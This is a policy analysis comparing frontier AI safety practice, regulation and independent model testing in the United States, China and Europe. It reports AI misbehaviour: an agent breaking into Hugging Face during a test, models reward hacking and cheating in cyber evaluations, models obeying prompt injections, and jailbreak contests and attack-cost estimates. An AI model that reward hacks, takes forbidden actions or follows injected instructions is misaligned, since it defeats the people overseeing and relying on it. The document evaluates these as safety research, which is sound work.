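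The Institute accepts much of this. It can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that their official documents are truthful. It left out some important practices, such as how well a company protects its model weights from theft, because companies rarely reveal enough to compare them. One of its reviewers described Current Harms as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", since benchmarks miss much of what happens to real users.

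Grades in the Index are closely linked to disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey are the top five, with an average grade of 1.83, and the four that didn't are the bottom four, with an average of 0.58. Answering may not have raised the grades. A company with a safety team and a published framework has more to report and more reason to report it, so care about safety could explain both the response and the higher grade. But in this sample, readers can't tell from the Index whether a low grade reflects weak safety practice or a failure to disclose.

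One reply is that disclosure is part of safe practice. If a company tests a model for help with biological weapons and tells nobody, outsiders can't find flaws in the test, and customers and governments can't act on the result. The company deserves an F for secrecy even if the test was good. This seems right, but it changes what the finding means. The Index gives good evidence that companies in all three regions fail to show that their models are safe, but weaker evidence, mostly from a single domain, that the models are unsafe.

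### Are the grades fair to Chinese companies?

A grader who looks for corporate pledges will tend to find fewer from companies in Beijing or Hangzhou than from those in San Francisco, as Hardin in effect acknowledged when both Chinese companies received failing grades in summer 2025. Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators are based on whether a company has joined a particular voluntary effort. One of these efforts is from the G7, of which China isn't a member, and another is from the European Union.

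The Institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The guide sorts the rules into national laws, local laws, technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how strongly each binds a company. Some voluntary standards are close to compulsory in practice, because regulators consult them when judging whether a company has obeyed the law. The Institute also admits that it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to follow its own pledges or a government standard that has yet to take effect.

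The guide seems to have helped the Chinese companies a little. The Institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", which implies that reviewers gave them credit for rules they have to follow. There was little to credit in Risk Assessment, where all three received an F. According to the guide, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a Chinese company that publishes nothing about them can't claim that a legal duty already covers them.

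The Western pledges also explain little of the gap. Dropping Information Sharing and recalculating from the letter grades shrinks the American lead over China only from 1.13 to 1.09. Chinese companies trail by much more on testing, frameworks and whistleblowing. A list of public documents can't show whether they do this work without disclosing it.

### Does the publisher's campaigning matter?

The Institute isn't a neutral examiner. In February 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Under Information Sharing, it also gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Another indicator gives credit for answering the survey, so a company can do better on two of the 37 indicators by cooperating with the Institute or agreeing with its cause.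 This probably affects the scores little, and it needn't favour the Americans, since according to Cumming the chief executive of Z.ai signed a statement with the same demand.

The reviewers matter more than these two indicators. The Institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and leaves the grading to them. But Axios notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Krueger, for one, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the Institute published with the results. Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check how far the seven reviewers disagreed, or whether one more sceptical of these concerns would have graded more leniently.

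A strict panel affects the companies' grades more than their ranking. If every reviewer marks strictly, all the scores fall, but Anthropic still finishes ahead of Mistral. The claim that safety is inadequate everywhere is easier to dispute, because it depends on the standard the panel chooses. This is clearest for Existential Safety, where someone who thinks losing control of AI is a remote possibility won't be troubled that six companies have no serious plan for it.

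Without that domain, DeepSeek and Mistral would still score below 0.7 on the other five, while xAI might pass, depending on how low its F was. Anthropic would still rank first, with grades from C+ to B+ in those five domains. A reader who rejects the Institute's view of existential risk can therefore still conclude that at least one Chinese and one European company have serious safety gaps. For the United States, that reader would have to rely on weaker evidence than a failing overall grade, such as xAI's F for Current Harms or Meta's D-.

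## What American, Chinese and European developers do, and what their laws require

Much of the regional gap in the AI Safety Index comes from how companies document their safety work, and what they document depends partly on the law. A company may publish a safety framework because California would otherwise fine it, or keep one private because its regulator only asks for a copy. Useful points of comparison across regions are whether developers have published frameworks, who tests their models, who can stop a release, and what developers must tell governments.

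### Safety practice at the American companies

All five American companies in the Index have published a framework, counting Google DeepMind as American because its owner is. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's was the most detailed. It sets out thresholds and risk tiers, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and has outsiders review the company's risk reports and check that it followed its own procedures. They also credited DeepMind with linking its thresholds to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation.

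The reviewers complained that outsiders often can't tell when these frameworks would take effect, because the thresholds seldom contain numbers. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "significant" help with a weapon. Unless it says in advance how much more often the novices would have to succeed, it can wait for the test result before deciding whether the help was significant.

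It's also unclear who would stop a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but company leaders can override it. At DeepMind, the Institute couldn't establish which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's doesn't name a decision-maker or an oversight body. At these four companies, the people who would have to cancel a launch seem to be the ones under commercial pressure to go ahead. Four of the five companies, including Anthropic, have also weakened earlier promises to pause.

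The companies do most of their testing themselves. The three leaders also bring in outside testers, and two reviewers found that OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks. But OpenAI and DeepMind pay their outside testers, and almost no company lets independent experts check the quality of its own evaluations. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model, and none of the nine companies in the Index ran one on its flagship model.

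Outside testing can also come too late, because a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI disclosed that its external testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. It deserves credit for this disclosure, since no other company explained how its external tests relate to internal use. The OpenAI agent that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was running on an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

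### What the states require

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main one. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains that the law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

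The statute defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Nationality isn't one of the criteria, so a Chinese or French company could qualify. Outsiders may not know whether one does, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. California doesn't set the thresholds in their safety frameworks, and no state official approves a model before release. A company can therefore comply more easily with a lax framework than with a demanding one, which gives it an incentive to write a lax one. But the law does make it risky to publish a framework and then ignore it.

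Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident in the statute involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. The law goes further on internal use by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models.

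New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The German Marshall Fund calls it almost identical to SB 53, apart from its scope, enforcement and treatment of whistleblowers. The RAISE Act also gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours compared with 15 days under SB 53. Illinois has a frontier safety law too, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the state laws that are in force or soon will be.

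In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Many legal experts expect lawsuits against the order, because the Constitution lets only Congress override state laws. The German Marshall Fund says the order may still discourage states from passing new ones.

### How Washington stopped a release without a safety law

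In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order the company to suspend it. The department later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol. The administration then lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending the standoff with Anthropic (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

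So the federal government can use export law to stop an American release, but that law was designed to control what foreigners may obtain. It doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what results would be acceptable. The administration has been working on standards for both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a presidential order in June set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine frontier models before release. By the end of July, the White House had shared draft standards with the companies, but not with the public.

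The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The companies are all five American developers in the Index and the chip designer Nvidia. Each agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of all this. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing.

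Officials met the companies in early December and agreed on dates. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

For xAI, which had no visible oversight body, this would be a real change. It would also address the reviewers' complaint that companies check their own work. But if each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the two choose the method together, lenient auditors may attract more customers than strict ones. The accord has no legal penalty for a company that misses the deadline.

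### The federal bills

Three bills in Congress would replace much of this with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They would also leave stronger state laws in place. As of 4 December 2026, none had passed.

**MONITOR.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a licence for advanced models, so developers would need approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Of the three, Schiff's bill is the clearest about who can stop a release.

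Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) have published **SAFE AI** as a discussion draft but have not introduced it as a bill. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

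The **FRONTIER** bill is the oldest, and its sponsors have not yet agreed on the changes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says it would have a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's work if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that this power covers development and internal use as well as release.

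The original FRONTIER bill would have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan now wants to override only the weaker state rules and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican who hadn't signed on to the changes.

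Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats will fall short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump could veto what passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which of the main ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

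Even a law with a simple aim can be hard to draft. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it in response to the Hugging Face break-in, two days after OpenAI disclosed it, but the bill might well not have applied to that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

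### China checks what a model says

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no safety framework. The reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, and gave Z.ai some more for how it handles incidents. All three got an F for Risk Assessment. Even so, the Chinese government has more control over the launch of a public chatbot than its counterparts in Europe or the United States do.

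China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service able to influence opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots. The regulator can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

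The assessment covers 31 risks listed in TC260-003, a technical document from 2024. They fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where errors have serious consequences. The company, or an assessor it hires, asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. Officials may then ask their own questions. The standards body has since turned the document into a recommended national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

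The limit on refusals is sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. But a percentage is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. The regulator may tolerate a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one political question in twenty, but a single useful answer about making a pathogen more contagious could be enough for an attacker. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can break into a computer network on its own, deceive its developers or speed up the design of its successor. According to the Institute's guide, no other binding national rule fills this gap.

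Since September 2025, China has also required services to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video in many settings, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. These labels may help against fraud and fake news, but they don't protect against a model that finds software flaws.

Chinese companies must report some problems quickly. Under the *Interim Measures*, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report the more serious ones, compared with California's 15 days. But neither duty would clearly apply if a company found in testing that a model was dangerous and nothing had yet gone wrong.

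The *Interim Measures* also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and they expressly exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to that public. DeepSeek needs clearance for its chatbot in China, but it's much less clear that it needs clearance to post a model's weights on a foreign website. So a user abroad may get a model that has passed no official check, and China's checks wouldn't have covered the most dangerous abilities anyway.

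### Voluntary Chinese work on frontier risk

China's binding rules leave out frontier risk, but its officials and researchers do address it. In September 2025, the standards body behind TC260-003 published the second version of an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

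Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, try to make their models misbehave before release, protect data, be more open and support research on frontier safety. These promises are similar to those American developers have made, but they don't include thresholds for holding a model back. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for Safety Frameworks, partly for signing commitments of this general kind, which one reviewer called "generic".

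The closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. Neither is among the companies in the Index. The framework covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and it sets two thresholds. A model that crosses neither may be released normally. If a model crosses the "yellow line", the developer should add safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory has applied these ideas in its own tests.

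DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai could therefore adopt a framework written in China for Chinese conditions, so the idea being foreign doesn't explain why they have none. Reviewers described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity". That criticism is harsh on companies that must obey detailed rules, but it is fair on frontier risk, which those rules hardly mention.

Chinese developers may run more safety tests than they publish. A company that expects questions from its regulator rather than from journalists has less reason to publish its results, and some companies may fear that describing a model's abilities frankly would draw the government's attention.

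### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Anthropic has the same duties as Mistral when it sells a comparable model in France. A developer from outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there for regulators to contact.

The Act sets two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers have additional duties. They must test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious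 incidents.

Under EU law, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Even this lower threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to justify the decision.

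The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter and have a model with systemic risk agree to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also send the office a report on the model before release. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and set out how the developer would decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

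Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's whole Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

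### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model or have experts do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

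The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. A developer may release a model once it has sent in its report, and officials can intervene later. This gives the Commission less control than China has over public chatbots, or than the United States would have under a licensing law. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some widely used ones aren't yet subject to fines.

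The Act usually doesn't apply to a foreign developer's model if the developer keeps it out of Europe or uses it only in its own laboratories abroad, even when an attacker elsewhere uses the model against Europeans. Europe can make foreign companies meet its standards for what they sell to Europeans, which is valuable, but this doesn't give it control over the world's frontier models.

### Why strict law hasn't produced a high-scoring company

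The Future of Life Institute found it dissonant that the EU leads in AI regulation while Mistral came last in its Index. Timing partly explains this. The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies often wait to comply until a law has consequences, and a grade from June is weak evidence of how well European enforcement works.

The reviewers and the regulator also look at different documents. Under the Code, developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Index could therefore have recorded no framework for Mistral even if the company had sent the AI Office a thorough one. California's law is weaker in most respects, but it requires publication, which may be one reason American frameworks are easier to find.

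The reviewers also graded some things that European law doesn't clearly require. A company's strategy for existential risk counts for a sixth of the overall score, although the Institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Mistral got an F in this domain and could meet all its legal duties without raising that grade.

None of this excuses Mistral, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same European duties and still publish their frameworks. Mistral also performed badly on safety benchmarks, and a confidential filing wouldn't change how its models behave. The Index shows that strict European law had not made Mistral open about safety by June 2026, but it can't show whether the law has made Mistral's models safer.

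The table below compares the main gaps. The company practices are those the Institute recorded in June 2026, and the European entries for those practices are based only on Mistral.

| Safety gap | United States | China | Europe | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no independent review of a company's own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| No human uplift trial on the flagship model | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
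| No clear internal body that can stop a release | At most companies | Yes | Yes | All three |
| No legal duty to get dangerous-capability tests approved before release | Yes; checks are voluntary | Yes; approval concerns content | Yes; developers report but need no approval | All three |
| No published safety framework | No; all five have one | Yes; all three lack one | Yes | China and Europe |
| No binding national or EU-wide law on frontier risk | Yes; only state laws | Yes; only guidance | No | United States and China |
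| Published pause commitments later weakened | Yes; four of five companies | None published | None published | United States |
| Compulsory pre-release test that leaves out frontier risk | No such test | Yes | No such test | China |
| Legal duty to have a framework, but little duty to publish it | No; California requires publication | No such duty | Yes, for developers that follow the Code | Europe |

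## Whether independent model tests show the same pattern

Missing frameworks and limited laws are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Outsiders can test that behaviour directly, without needing the company to answer a survey. Their results are a useful check on the AI Safety Index, in which the American companies scored well above the Chinese ones and Mistral came last.

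The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched one of the broadest comparisons, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks cover excessive token use, manipulative design and ideological bias, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also lists cybersecurity and data protection. Developers differ most clearly on two further behaviours, reward hacking and obeying prompt injections. A model reward hacks when it exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in something the model reads, such as an email.

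The table gives the rates that the two outlets reported. Lower is better, and a dash means that neither outlet gave a figure.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% | Close behind Google |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% | – |
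| Google DeepMind (London, US owner) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% | – |
| Google DeepMind (London, US owner) | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | – | 2.3% |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | – | 64.7% |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | – | 94.3% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results on reward hacking, which fits the companies' lead in the Index. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But results for closed American models alone range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so an American average would describe almost none of them.

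Google DeepMind's results are the hardest to explain by region. One of its models has the highest reward-hacking rate that either outlet reported, and a newer one has the lowest rate for prompt injection. Both count as European results if DeepMind is considered British.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios, and a few unusual ones could change a model's rate considerably.

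### Gray Swan's ties to developers

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models are in the comparison. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, so there's no obvious sign of favouritism.

Gray Swan's longer relationship with American developers could matter more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to design a prompt-injection contest that Gray Swan reported on in March 2026. In the contest, 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model was immune (Dziemian, 2026). After an earlier contest, Gray Swan gave the developers that co-sponsored it the full set of attacks so that they could test their next models against them. A developer that has practised on a tester's attacks will probably do better on that tester's next benchmark. This is a legitimate way to make a model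 safer, but it could also give Gray Swan's partners an advantage that wouldn't fully carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

The government testers aren't wholly separate from Gray Swan either. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped with the March contest. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and receives data from the competition. Agreement among the three organisations about a model is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among testers who had never shared attacks.

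### How much closed American models differ

Tests by the research organisation FAR.AI also show a spread among American models, independently of Gray Swan's numbers. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four closed American models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably, meaning to get it to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that the strongest model would cost more than a hundred times as much to jailbreak as the weakest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

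Models from a single company can differ too. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. Against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, they succeeded 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Switching from the most robust version of GPT-5.6 to the least robust would more than double attackers' success rate, even though the supplier and its country would stay the same.

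Those figures also show why results from different tests aren't directly comparable. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the three versions, succeeded only 3.1% of the time. A tester who counts single attempts would report a very different rate for the same model than one who allows fifteen.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models for Cisco, which sells security products. They used both single prompts and longer conversations, and the models' ranking depended on whether they counted one kind of test or both.

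The UK AI Security Institute has also compared American models on cheating, which it defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. This reverses the order of the two developers in Gray Swan's reward hacking results, though the models and tasks were different. The order of the top developers seems to depend on the model version and the test, and a ranking of countries based on it would be no more stable.

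### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has published the most detailed comparisons of American and Chinese models. It is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models on harmful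 requests made with public jailbreaks.

By the following summer, the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out that June. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

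GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks where the request didn't sound malicious, though they involved writing working exploits for known software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology benchmark measured how willingly and in how much detail a model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

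CAISI has an interest in the outcome. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Political pressure has grown since then. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

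This doesn't make the measurements wrong. CAISI published results favourable to Z.ai, and anyone can download the same weights. But CAISI's hijacking and safeguard benchmarks are private, so others can't repeat those tests exactly. It would be easier to rule out bias if a tester from a country with no stake in the competition found gaps of a similar size.

### Region or openness?

More seriously, CAISI's comparison, like the Index, can't show whether differences come from the developer's region or from whether the model is open-weight. In the safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, all the American models were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, with the companies' system-level safeguards switched on. These safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks requests about weapons, are separate from the model's own training to refuse.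 CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and added no such safeguards.

CAISI's set-up is right for measuring what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 could do with it, because the downloaded model comes without Z.ai's filters. But the set-up can't show that Chinese developers take less care than American ones, because it leaves out whatever protections Z.ai runs on its own service. CAISI says that tests through that service might have given different results, especially for security and safeguards.

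Comparing open American models with open Chinese ones would better test whether region matters. In Gray Swan's figures, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron, an American open-weight model, and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi, a Chinese one. This shows that an open-weight model from an American company can be very easy to manipulate, but two models are too few to show that Chinese open-weight models are safer in general.

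The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, with three open-weight models, two Chinese and one from Nvidia. Claude did better than all three. Ubicloud attributes part of the difference to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The reasoning could contain forbidden material even when the final answer looked harmless, so a benchmark that grades only the answer would miss it.

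Open-weight models also differ. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) found that Meta's Llama models had some of the largest gaps between how well they resisted single requests and how well they held up over a conversation, while a small Gemma model from Google was more consistent. The paper tentatively links this difference to what each developer prioritised. Meta had said that developers who use Llama are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral defended its Index grade in almost the same way. Meta, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, have thus made much the same choice about who should do the safety work.

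CAISI's 2025 test could have helped to separate the two effects, because it included gpt-oss, an open-weight American model. But the announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers can't tell how gpt-oss did. To compare the closed American models with Chinese equivalents, an evaluator could test Chinese companies' own hosted services with their filters switched on, as CAISI did for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the gap shrank a lot, the missing filters would explain much of it. A gap that stayed the same would be better evidence of a difference between the developers.

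Openness probably explains a good part of the measured gap, but the available tests don't show how much. It also doesn't excuse a weak model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that people who host an open-weight model themselves want reasonable alignment built in by default.

### Capability and censorship are different questions

The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 measured the model's ability to attack computers, not how well its safeguards worked. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. In the benchmark, models try to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, TechInformed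 reports.

CAISI notes that it tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off, so their scores reflect what the models can do without those safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. A model with a low score, like Kimi K3, can do less damage if its safeguards are weak, but the low score isn't evidence of careful development. If models were ranked by how dangerous they would be with every protection removed, the American ones would come first.

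Region has a much clearer effect on censorship. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Later, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. One would expect this from companies whose regulator checks political content before launch. Censorship is a different problem from helping someone make a weapon, but these results suggest that developers can shape a model's behaviour to suit what a regulator checks, which is mildly hopeful for rules on dangerous capabilities.

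### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies could address some of these doubts by releasing their own test results. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI.

That seems to be typical. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that it found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and that only nine had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a model, for example on harmful outputs or dangerous capabilities, and excluded general statements that a company had run evaluations. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests.

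To calculate the percentage, SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and didn't extend a main model's results to its variants, so a company that tested one model well and released it in ten sizes could score 10%. The study also has no American comparison group, and, as with the Index, a missing result doesn't prove that no test was run. The count confirms that Chinese developers disclose little, but it doesn't show how much less they disclose than American companies that also release many versions of a model.

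### The missing European results

These sources provide very little evidence about Europe. Neither press account of the Frontier Hazard Tracker gives a figure for a European model, and CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones.

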